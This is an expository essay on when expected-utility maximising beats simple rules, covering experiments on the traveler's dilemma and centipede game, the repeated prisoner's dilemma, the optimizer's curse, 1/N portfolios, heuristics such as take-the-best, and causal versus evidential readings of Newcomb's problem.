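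Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt tested the game in 1999 with economics students at the University of Virginia, playing for real money. According to Scientific American, claims could range from 80 to 200 cents, and the bonus and the equal penalty varied from 5 to 80 cents. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to claim 80 cents, whatever the size of the bonus. But the average claim was 180 cents when the bonus was 5 cents, and 120 cents when it was 80 cents.

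The larger the bonus, the more confident a maximiser must be that the other player will claim a high number before claiming one too. If the other player will claim either 200 or 80, and the bonus is R, claiming 199 has a higher expected payoff than claiming 80 when the chance of a 200 is greater than R/(119 + R). That threshold is 4% for a bonus of 5 cents and 40% for a bonus of 80 cents.

The students also played repeatedly. With a large bonus, their claims fell towards 80 over time, as they would if players kept undercutting each other. With a small bonus, claims rose towards 200, the opposite of what undercutting would produce.

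Ariel Rubinstein ran a larger, unpaid web survey from 2002 to 2004. About 2,500 people due to attend his lectures chose a number from 180 to 300, with a bonus of 5. Fewer than one in seven chose 180, the Nash equilibrium, and 55% chose 300. Those who chose 295 to 299 took 96 seconds on average, while those who chose 300 or anything from 181 to 294 took about 70. This fits Rubinstein's guess that people who chose a little below the maximum had thought about undercutting, but only for a few steps. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) includes an experiment that varied the limits on claims and the size of the bonus from round to round, and also found that players differ in how far they reason.

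Most of these people weren't game theorists, so they may have failed to see the argument for claiming the minimum. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, tested this with 51 members of the Game Theory Society, who played the original game with claims from 2 to 100. Each member submitted one strategy to use against all 50 others and stated what they expected the others to do on average. The researchers drew one member at random and paid them 20 times their average payoff. That member had averaged $85 and received $1,700. Someone who always claimed 2 could have averaged at most $4, for a prize of $80.

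Of the 45 members who submitted a single number, only three chose 2. Another 23 chose a number from 95 to 99, and ten chose 100. Becker and colleagues explain the high claims with a model of three types of player. One type always claims 100, another always claims 2, and the third gives the best reply to the claims it expects. The third type also claims high numbers because the first type exists.

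Moro, Auday and Tohmé (2018), in *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma*, find this unsatisfactory, because experts who know they are playing other experts have little reason to doubt each other's rationality. But a player who can follow the argument may not act on it. Claiming 100 is never the best choice for someone who wants only money, whatever they believe about the others, yet ten of the 45 experts claimed it. So an expert who doubted that all the others would maximise their winnings was right.

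A player can also reach a high claim without predicting what the other player will do. Moro and colleagues describe a rule, proposed by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass in 2012, of choosing the claim whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best reply would have earned. A player who claims 2 when the other claims 100 gets 4 instead of 101, a regret of 97. Claims from 96 to 100 never lead to a regret of more than 3. If both players keep to that range and apply the rule again, only 97 remains. In the population above, 97 earns 85.9 on average, 0.3 less than the best claim. If the bonus is 50 or more, the rule leads to a claim of 2, which fits the lower claims people make when the bonus is large.

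This rule also fails if both players know that both follow it. A player who is certain that the other will claim 97 minimises regret by claiming 96, and the undercutting starts again. Basu says that he would claim about 95 and expect his opponent, like him, to ignore the argument for going lower. Other theorists have argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, a view called superrationality.

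### Taking the pot or passing it on

Robert Rosenthal introduced a game in 1981 in which players take turns instead of choosing at the same time. It is now called the centipede game. At each turn, a player either stops the game and takes the larger share of a pot, or continues and lets the pot double. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) describes a version with six turns, in which the players receive these amounts in dollars:

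| When the game stops | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 (player 1 decides) | 4 | 1 |
| Turn 2 (player 2 decides) | 2 | 8 |
| Turn 3 (player 1 decides) | 16 | 4 |
| Turn 4 (player 2 decides) | 8 | 32 |
| Turn 5 (player 1 decides) | 64 | 16 |
| Turn 6 (player 2 decides) | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | 256 | 64 |

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, working out the last decision first and using it to work out the one before. At turn 6, player 2 gets $128 by stopping and $64 by continuing, so player 2 stops. Player 1 expects this at turn 5 and stops to get $64 instead of $32. The same comparison applies at every earlier turn, so player 1 stops at once. Player 1 gets $4 and player 2 gets $1, although they would have got $256 and $64 by continuing at every turn.

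As in the traveler's dilemma, a modest doubt that the other player will stop changes the best choice. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will continue with probability p, and plans to stop at turn 3 if that happens. Continuing at turn 1 then earns 16p + 2(1 − p) on average, which is more than the 4 earned by stopping if p is greater than 1/7. The threshold is the same for both players at every turn except the last.

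Reinhard Selten described a similar problem in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one after another. In each town, the store earns 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if it accepts the competitor, and 0 if it starts a price war. In the last town, the store has nobody left to frighten, so it accepts the competitor. By backward induction, it does the same in every town and earns 40 in total. If it could frighten off the first 17 competitors by threatening a price war, and then accepted the last three, it would earn 91. Like Jones in Frank's briefcase example, the store would lose money by carrying out its threat.

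McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first well-known experiment on the centipede game, described in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). According to EconPort, an economics website, the first player stopped immediately in only 7% of games with four turns, 1% of games with six turns, and 15% of games with higher payoffs. Players usually continued for a few turns and then stopped.

McKelvey and Palfrey argue that players continue because they don't know what kind of partner they have. If a few people are altruists who like to see the pot grow, a maximiser gains by continuing for a while in case the partner is one of them. Their data can be fitted by assuming that about 5% of players are altruists. But altruism can't be the whole explanation. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* reports experiments in which the pot stayed the same size, so continuing could never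 benefit both players, and players still often failed to stop at the first turn. One model in the study assumes that people make mistakes and that others allow for this.

Chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead, so researchers have tested whether they play the centipede game differently. In *Field centipedes* (2009), Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first turn, and that every grandmaster did. But in *Checkmate* (2011), Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff had 16 grandmasters play the game, and none stopped at the first turn.

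Levitt and colleagues also had their chess players race to 100 by taking turns to add small numbers to a running total. A player can solve this game by backward induction without guessing what the opponent believes. Many of them solved it, but those who did well were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game. This suggests that the ability to reason backwards doesn't determine when people stop. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory experiment, chess players were less likely to stop at once against students than against other chess players, which suggests that their expectations about the opponent mattered. Different expectations might also explain why the two groups of grandmasters behaved so differently, but neither study settles this.

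Backward induction has another problem in games where players take turns. If player 1 continues at turn 1, player 2 has seen something that common knowledge of rationality rules out. Player 2 might treat it as a slip, or as a sign that player 1 will continue again. If player 2 thinks the chance that player 1 will continue again is greater than 1/7, continuing is the better choice, and if player 1 foresees this, player 1 has a reason to continue at turn 1. An article in Scientific American notes that players can make moves that conflict with the assumption, and attributes the clash between logic and intuition in the traveler's dilemma to common knowledge of rationality. Basu called for a new kind of formal reasoning to resolve this. Brandenburger replied in *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory* that it already exists in interactive epistemology, a field that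 analyses what players believe about each other's rationality. He says that it often gives the more intuitive answers that Basu wants.

### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

Two players who meet many times in a prisoner's dilemma can reward cooperation and punish defection, but this does not sustain cooperation if both know which round is the last and reason backwards from it. In a ten-round game, for example, each player might get 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In round 10, no later round remains in which to reward or punish, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 9 can change that, so they defect in round 9 as well, and so on back to round 1. They earn 10 each, when cooperating throughout would have earned them 30 each.

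This argument works only if the players know which round is the last. Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability w of another. Tit-for-tat, a well-known rule for such games, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's last move. A maximiser who faces a tit-for-tat player earns 3/(1 − w) on average by always cooperating, 5 + w/(1 − w) by always defecting, and 5/(1 − w²) by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Cooperating is at least as good as both alternatives when w is 2/3 or more, so calculation and habit lead to the same behaviour when another round is likely enough.

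Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited experts to submit rules for the repeated game and matched every rule against every other. The first tournament had 14 entries and games of 200 rounds. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, and it won. After publishing the results, Axelrod ran a second tournament with 62 entries and games that ended at random, and tit-for-tat won again.

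Tit-for-tat can't earn more than its partner in any single game, because it defects only after the partner has defected. It won because it earned well with many partners, while rules designed to exploit others often ended up in long runs of mutual defection. Its success also depended on the other entries. Among players who always defect, it would earn slightly less than they do, because it cooperates once with each of them.

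David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that habitual reciprocators can change how maximisers behave, even if they are very rare and everyone knows when the game will end. Consider a player with two possible plans for ten rounds:

| Plan | Earns against tit-for-tat | Earns against constant defection |
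|---|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 14 | 10 |
| Cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in round 10 in any case | 32 | 9 |

Starting with cooperation gains 18 if the partner follows tit-for-tat and loses 1 if the partner always defects. So it is the better plan if the chance of tit-for-tat is greater than 1 in 19, or about 5%. In a game of n rounds, the threshold is 1/(2n − 1), which is about 0.5% for 100 rounds. Above that threshold, maximisers can't all defect in every round, because each of them would gain by trying cooperation first.

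Maximisers also have a reason to hide that they are maximisers. A player who defects early reveals that they aren't following tit-for-tat, and both players can then expect defection for the rest of the game. Maximisers therefore imitate reciprocators until the end is near, which makes cooperating even safer than in the table. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit. This limit depends on the payoffs and the chance of meeting a reciprocator, but not on the length of the game, so the players cooperate in most rounds if the game is long enough.

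Maximisers cooperate only if they think the partner might retaliate against defection. If their only doubt is whether the partner is another maximiser or someone who always cooperates, they do best by defecting in every round, because neither type of partner would punish defection.

In this setting, maximisers earn more when they are less certain about each other. Those who know that their partner is a maximiser earn 1 per round, while those who suspect it may be a reciprocator earn 3 in most rounds. The maximiser can also earn more than the reciprocator it imitates. In the ten-round example, it earns 32 and its tit-for-tat partner earns 27.

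### Agents with only anger and gratitude

People who reciprocate feel grateful when someone helps them and angry when someone cheats them, and they rarely think of themselves as following tit-for-tat. Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation* (2012), simulated agents that have these two emotions and no information about payoffs. A partner's cooperation adds to an agent's gratitude, and a partner's defection adds to its anger. An agent changes its behaviour when the relevant emotion reaches a threshold, which is one, two or three defections for a cooperating agent and one, two or three acts of cooperation for a defecting agent. The possible pairs of thresholds give nine characters.

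Each emotional agent played 200 rounds against each of six opponents. One always defected, one always cooperated, one chose at random, and one played tit-for-tat. Joss played tit-for-tat but with a 10% chance of defecting at random. Tester started by defecting and then tried to exploit any partner that didn't retaliate. An emotional agent that started by cooperating and had both thresholds set at one behaved exactly like tit-for-tat, because an agent that changes its behaviour after a single defection or a single act of cooperation is copying its partner's last move. Against the random opponent, for example, both scored 462, 466, 448, 445 and 424 in five games.

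The comparison between quick-tempered and tolerant agents is more informative. Both agents in the table start by cooperating and forgive once their opponent cooperates, but the quick-tempered agent defects after its opponent defects once and the tolerant agent after three defections. The first number in each cell is the emotional agent's average score and the second is its opponent's.

| Opponent | Quick-tempered agent | Tolerant agent |
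|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 199, 204 | 197, 212 |
| Always cooperates | 600, 600 | 600, 600 |
| Random | 449, 451 | 372, 630 |
| Tit-for-tat | 600, 600 | 600, 600 |
| Tester | 533, 533 | 443, 668 |
| Joss | 228, 233 | 449, 523 |

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues judge the agents mainly by the combined score of both players, and the tolerant agent is the best of the nine characters on that measure. Its games against all six opponents produce a combined total of 5,896, compared with 5,231 for the quick-tempered agent's games. They note that tolerance usually lowers the agent's own score, as it does here against Random and Tester.

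Against Joss, however, tolerance nearly doubles the agent's own score. When Joss defects at random, the quick-tempered agent retaliates, Joss retaliates in turn, and the next random defection can leave both defecting for the rest of the game. The tolerant agent ignores occasional defections. This gain raises the tolerant agent's total over the six opponents to 2,662, slightly more than the quick-tempered agent's 2,609. Without Joss, its total would be about 7% lower than the quick-tempered agent's. Which temper scores better therefore depends on how often opponents defect by accident and how often they defect to exploit others.

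No agent in the simulation maximises expected utility, so the results don't show that emotions do better than calculation. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues describe tit-for-tat as rational because it responds to payoffs, but it too is a fixed rule. A maximiser that knew its opponent always cooperates would defect in every round and earn 1,000, whereas both emotional agents earned 600 against that opponent. A maximiser that knew it was facing Random would also always defect and earn about 600, whereas the quick-tempered agent earned 449. But the emotional agents don't need to know anything about their opponents.

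Adding moods to such agents doesn't always improve their results. *Stability of human-inspired agent societies* (Collenette, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) compared agents that have only emotions with agents that also have moods. The purely emotional agents did better in groups with a mixture of strategies, and the moody agents did better in groups where everyone used the same strategy.

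## When values and probabilities are estimates

Players in the traveler's dilemma know exactly what every outcome will pay, but someone choosing a job, a supplier or an investment has to estimate what each option is worth. Errors in those estimates can make a maximiser do badly even when no other agent is involved.

### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose ten options have true values that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent estimates each value with an error that has a standard deviation of 3. The estimates are unbiased, so each is as likely to be too high as too low. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 4.9, but the option's true value is only about 0.5, because the option ranked first mostly as a result of being overestimated.

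Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect, the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks it is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. If the true values are one unit apart, it averages 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of the 0.22 they first printed, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If the values are three units apart, the disappointment averages 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time.

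Being disappointed isn't the same as doing worse than someone else. A commenter on the forum post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* pointed out that the curse doesn't make people who optimise worse off than people who don't, under fairly weak assumptions about the errors. Someone who picked one of the ten options at random would get 0 on average, while the maximiser gets 0.5. Looking at more options makes the disappointment larger and the result better:

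| Number of options | Highest estimate, on average | True value of that option, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.03 |

The maximiser loses when it compares uncertain estimates with an option whose value it knows better. Suppose the agent already has a familiar option worth exactly 1. If it trusts its estimates of the ten new options, it gives up the familiar one about 99% of the time, because the highest estimate is nearly always above 1. It ends up with about 0.5 on average, while a rule-follower who never tries anything new keeps the option worth 1.

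In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge by Bayes' rule before choosing. If true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s, and errors have a standard deviation of e, the agent should multiply each estimate by s²/(s² + e²). Here that factor is 1/10, so an estimate of 4.9 becomes 0.49 and the agent keeps the familiar option. It would switch only if an estimate exceeded 10, which happens less than 1% of the time with ten options but a little over half the time with 1,000.

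This shrinking can change the order of the estimates when some are more accurate than others, but not when all are equally noisy. An estimate of 4 with an error of 3 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 1 with an error of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8. An agent that takes the highest raw estimate will therefore tend to choose the options it knows least about. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the same point, and suggests that the curse is why people tend to find their chosen checkout queue slower than they expected.

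The agent needs to know s and e to do this correctly. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects that people often lack this information, and that an agent without it only replaces errors in its estimates with errors in the correction. In the example, an agent that thought true values had a standard deviation of 3 would only halve its estimates. The highest estimate would still average 2.4 after halving, so the agent would usually give up the familiar option for something worse.

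Companies such as Meta run large numbers of A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. If a company launches the versions that test best, its estimates of their benefits will be too high. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses shrinking to correct for this. A company can use its earlier tests to see how much true effects usually vary, but somebody choosing a career has no such record. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that, even with good data, the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate value for the chosen option or wants to avoid choosing a worse one.

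### Optimised portfolios against equal division

Investors face a similar problem on a larger scale. In 1952, Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares only about the mean and variance of returns should divide money among risky assets. His solution requires the mean and variance of each asset's return and the covariance of each pair, which comes to 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. An investor who puts an equal share into each of N assets, a rule known as 1/N, needs none of these numbers.

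DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. The data included American industries, national share indexes and portfolios of companies grouped by size. Each model used past returns to choose a portfolio, which the researchers then scored on later returns. They used three measures:

- The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation.
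- The certainty equivalent is the riskless return that the investor would accept in place of the portfolio.
- Turnover is the amount of trading that the strategy requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures. A 2006 draft of the paper, DeMiguel and colleagues' *1/N*, includes an example that explains why. Two assets each return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The investor should put half in each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the optimising formula puts 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first.

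If both assets really return 8%, this portfolio has the same average return as an equal split but a standard deviation of about 26% instead of 20%. If the second asset is the one that returns 9%, the portfolio earns only 2.6% a year, compared with 8.5% for the equal split. An error of one percentage point isn't unusual, because with ten years of data the estimated difference between the two assets' returns has a standard error of about 0.9 points. For a single asset, the standard error is about 6.3 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take 400 years of data.

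Using figures typical of American shares, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic optimising model would need more than 3,000 months of data for 25 assets, and more than 6,000 for 50, before it could be expected to beat 1/N. Investors usually use 60 or 120 months. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Jason Collins quotes a popular version of this result, that an investor with fifty funds would need about five hundred years of data, but warns that the research behind it is less straightforward. For example, the calculation covers only the basic model, although simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated models also need very long records.

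They recommended 1/N as a benchmark that other strategies should have to beat, not as a strategy to follow. They expect optimising to do better than 1/N if the investor has a long record of past returns, there are few assets, and the best possible portfolio is much better than an equal split.

Defenders of optimisation object that the test relied on poor information. *In Defense of Optimization*, a 2010 article by Mark Kritzman and colleagues, blames the use of short samples to estimate returns and argues that optimised portfolios do better with longer samples or simple, plausible assumptions. Benefits Canada, a trade publication that cites the article, criticises 1/N for making no use of what investors already know. The rule's allocation also depends on which assets are listed. An employee who follows it would put 90% into shares if a pension plan offered nine share funds and one bond fund,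 but 10% if it offered one share fund and nine bond funds.

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison on six of the datasets, with returns up to 2023. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios. The "hindsight" column uses the portfolio that was best for the same returns it is scored on, while the next column uses a portfolio chosen from only the previous 120 months of returns.

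| Dataset | Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 11 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 11 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| National share indexes | 9 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| US market, size and value | 3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Companies by size and value, and the market | 21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| The same, with size, value and momentum | 24 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

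The basic optimising model did worse than equal division on four datasets and better on two, though only the differences for industries and for the last dataset were statistically significant. It did best on the datasets with the most assets, which seems to contradict the advice to optimise only when there are few. The last dataset also had the most to gain from optimising, because the best possible portfolio's advantage over equal division was largest there. That doesn't explain the result with 21 assets, where this advantage was smaller than for US industries. The result on the last dataset also depends on the measure used, since the same model did significantly worse than equal division by certainty equivalent.

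No strategy in the study beat 1/N on every dataset and measure, but more strategies beat it in at least one case than in the original paper. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this increase to more volatile markets. They also used all the earlier data instead of only the last 120 months, which addresses part of Kritzman's complaint, and still found no strategy that systematically beat 1/N.

Several other papers have proposed strategies that beat 1/N. Li re-tests 13 of these strategies on many datasets, because a researcher who uses only a few datasets may happen to choose ones that suit the strategy. Anyone who tries many strategies and reports the best is also likely to overestimate how well it performs, for the same reason as the agent with ten options.

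### Why ignoring information can help

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues see 1/N as one example of a general pattern, in which simple rules predict better than complex ones because they ignore information. Their best-known rule is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger. They first consider the most reliable clue, such as whether either city is the capital. If one is, they choose it. Otherwise they move to the next clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. They decide by the first clue that separates the cities, even if all the remaining clues point the other way.

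A statistician would more likely use regression, which gives every clue a weight and adds them up. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the two methods on 20 datasets covering subjects such as city populations and house prices. Each method learned from half the cases in a dataset and then made predictions about the other half.

| Method | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
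|---|---|---|
| Regression | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Counting clues with equal weights | 73% | 69% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but lost more accuracy on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. The model has learned accidental features of its sample as well as real patterns. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) connects overfitting with the optimizer's curse. An agent that chooses the decision that did best on past data will tend to overestimate how well that decision will do in future, because its past success was partly luck.

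Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the result by dividing the average squared error of a prediction into three parts: bias, variance and unpredictable noise. The bias part is the squared difference between a method's average prediction and the true value. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. A simple rule often has more bias and less variance than a flexible one.

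Suppose a fund's true average return is 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 20%. One investor always assumes that funds return 8%, an estimate with no variance but a bias of 2 percentage points, which gives a squared error of 4. Another averages the fund's past returns. This removes the bias, but the variance after n years is 400/n, so the average squared error is 40 after ten years and takes 100 years to fall to 4. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, uses the term "bias bias" for the habit of worrying about bias and forgetting variance.

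The investor could also combine the two methods. After ten years, the best combination gives a weight of about 9% to the fund's past returns and 91% to the fixed guess of 8%. Its average squared error is about 3.6, slightly less than the 4 from the guess alone, so an investor who ignores past returns loses very little accuracy.

In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best and counting clues are both equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior beliefs, while ordinary regression uses no prior beliefs. In their simulations, models between these extremes predicted better than either. They concluded that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it, and that the success of heuristics doesn't show that knowing less is an advantage.

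Some crude-looking rules for choosing a portfolio are also equivalent to calculations that allow for errors in their inputs. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes a 2012 proof that an investor who guards against a range of possible errors in their model moves towards equal division as that range grows, and reaches it in the limit. It also describes a 2003 result by Jagannathan and Ma, in which forbidding the investor to bet against assets has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated covariances.

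Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, would object to reducing heuristics to calculation in this way. They distinguish risk, where the agent knows all the options, consequences and probabilities, from uncertainty, where it doesn't. They accept that probability theory is the best tool for risk, but argue that most important decisions involve uncertainty and need simple, robust rules. An agent that doesn't know what could go wrong also can't work out how far to shrink its estimates.

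### When an agent should keep a habit

The economist Ronald Heiner used a similar idea in 1983 to explain why people have habits at all. His condition applies to an agent that usually does one thing and could do something else when it thinks the situation calls for it. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, gives the derivation. Let p be the chance that the situation really calls for the exception. The agent makes the exception with probability r when it should and with probability w when it shouldn't. A correct exception gains g and a mistaken one loses l, compared with the habit. Being flexible is better than keeping the habit if

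prg − (1 − p)wl > 0, or r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p.

Suppose a driver's usual road is jammed on 10% of days. A detour saves her 10 minutes when the road is jammed and adds 5 minutes when it isn't. The threshold is (5/10) × (0.9/0.1), or 4.5, so she should consider the detour only if she is more than 4.5 times as likely to take it on a jammed day as on a clear one. If she takes it on 80% of jammed days and 20% of clear days, her ratio is 4. Correct detours save her an average of 0.8 minutes a day, and mistaken ones add 0.9, so she would do better to take the usual road every day.

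She judges the traffic correctly on 80% of days, but that is not enough, because jams are rare and most of her alarms are false. If she took the detour on only 16% of clear days, her ratio would be 5 and flexibility would save her about 0.08 minutes a day.

Heiner concluded that uncertainty makes behaviour more predictable, because agents are less reliable in more volatile surroundings and so give up more of their options. In a 1991 paper, Langlois and Thomas Miceli pointed out that stable surroundings also produce habits, though of another kind. Their model can be illustrated with a farmer choosing among three crops. One earns 3 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, the second does the reverse, and the third, a hardy crop, earns 2 in any year.

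If the farmer's forecasts are right 80% of the time, following them earns 2.4 on average. That beats the hardy crop, and it also beats always planting the same specialised crop unless more than 80% of years are of the same kind. If the forecasts are right only 60% of the time, following them earns 1.8. The farmer should then always plant the hardy crop, unless more than two thirds of years are of the same kind, in which case the farmer should always plant the crop that suits those years. So a farmer might follow a fixed rule of specialising because the weather hardly changes, or of planting the hardy crop because the weather is too hard to predict.

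Heiner's claim still holds if forecasts get worse as the weather becomes more volatile. But Langlois and Miceli show that a farmer could stop using forecasts as volatility rises and then start using them again as it rises further, depending on how quickly the forecasts get worse.

### A maximiser that knows its own limits

A defender of maximising can reply that the agents who lost in these examples maximised badly. The driver treated each sign of a jam as if it were certain. If she had used Bayes' rule, she would have known that only 31% of her alarms were correct, because she gets a correct alarm on 8% of days and a false one on 18%. Taking the detour after an alarm adds about 0.4 minutes to her trip on average. A driver who maximises expected utility with the right probabilities stays on the usual road, so she looks as if she is following a habit.

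The same reply applies to the agent with ten options, who keeps the familiar one after shrinking its estimates, and to an investor who distrusts their estimates enough to divide money equally. A maximiser can also take the effort of thinking into account. Langlois and Miceli note that the hardy crop could instead stand for paying 1 to find out what the weather will be. The farmer would then earn 3 − 1 = 2 every year, so paying is worthwhile only if following a free guess would earn less. By this argument, heuristics do well only when a good enough maximiser would have chosen them.

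This reply is convincing in examples where the probabilities are given. But it can become as empty as the claim that every consistent agent maximises utility, if its defenders wait to see which rule did best and then credit the maximiser with choosing it. To avoid this, its defenders must specify what a maximiser should do before anyone knows the result. The portfolio studies tested methods specified in this way. Several of the 14 models used Bayesian shrinking or other corrections for estimation error, and they still failed to beat 1/N consistently. DeMiguel and colleagues found that such corrections only moderately reduced the amount of data needed.

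But 1/N didn't consistently beat the best of those models either, so the evidence favours heuristics mainly over agents that treat their estimates as exact. A good heuristic does about as well as an agent that allows for errors in its estimates, and is much easier to use.

A maximiser that also optimises its own thinking faces a further difficulty, known as the regress objection. To decide whether finding out the weather is worth 1, the farmer has to know how reliable her guesses are. Suppose she could learn this by giving up 0.2 to study her past guesses. She should do so only if the answer is likely enough to change what she plants, and working that out also takes effort. Each decision about whether to think raises another of the same kind, so an agent that tried to calculate all of them would never get as far as deciding what to plant.

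Leonard Savage seems to have had a similar worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked in 1967 whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes, or whether that would "entail paradox", as he was inclined to believe but couldn't prove. His example of betting on a remote digit of π shows part of the problem. An agent that fully complies with probability theory can't be uncertain about the digit, because its value follows logically from things the agent already knows, so the agent can't treat computing the digit as a source of new information.

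I. J. Good suggested a way around this in 1983. The agent can imagine an accomplice who knows the digit but doesn't reveal it, and can then be consistently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. This lets the agent assign probabilities to its possible values and work out how much computing is worth doing to find the digit. Good's suggestion doesn't stop the regress, because working that out also takes time.

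An agent can stop the regress by not calculating at some level. It might have a habit of thinking for an hour about a house and a minute about a restaurant, or it might stop when further thought no longer changes its mind. It then follows a rule at that level, even if it maximises expected utility below it. If it tried to justify the stopping rule by calculation, the regress would begin again.

The cost matters less when an agent can use one decision many times. If the farmer spends 3 once on studying her forecasts and plants for 30 years, the study costs her 0.1 a year. If she has been following the forecasts and learns that they are right only 60% of the time, switching to the hardy crop would earn her an extra 0.2 a year. She can't know beforehand whether the study will pay for itself, but she only has to decide once whether to do it.

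The regress also applies only to agents that try to calculate the best way to think. An observer who knows the farmer's forecasts and the weather can work out which rule earns most on average, without the farmer doing the sum. Farmers might arrive at the same rule by copying neighbours who did well. Expected utility can then explain why the rule is good, even though no farmer calculated expected utility to choose what to plant.

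## When the choice has been predicted

Someone who predicts a maximiser's choice can set its options to match. The farmer's best rule doesn't depend on what anyone predicts she will plant, because predictions don't change the weather. The best-known example of options set by prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

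A player faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined her and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to leave the $1,000 behind. She knows this and that he is right about 99% of players, whichever choice they make.

| | If he expected one box | If he expected both | Average |
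|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 (99%) | $0 (1%) | $990,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 (1%) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) credits Nozick with noticing two seemingly valid ways to reason about this choice. If the player takes only the opaque box, it very probably contains the million, and if she takes both, it is very probably empty. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both gets her $1,000 more either way.

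### Causal and evidential expected utility

Both arguments are based on maximising expected utility, but with different probabilities. Let K be a state of the world that the agent can't control, such as "the million is in the box", and let u(A, K) be the utility of act A in that state.

- Evidential expected utility is the sum of P(K given A) × u(A, K) over all states.
- Causal expected utility is the sum of P(K) × u(A, K) over all states.

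Evidential decision theorists treat the act as evidence about the state. If utility equals money, their formula gives the averages in the table, so they take one box. They would do so even with a much worse predictor, as long as he was right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theorists ignore this evidence because the act can't change what is in the box. If m is the probability that the million is there, taking one box has a causal expected utility of 1,000,000m, and taking both has 1,000,000m + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever m is, just as defecting is better in the prisoner's dilemma however likely the other player is to cooperate.

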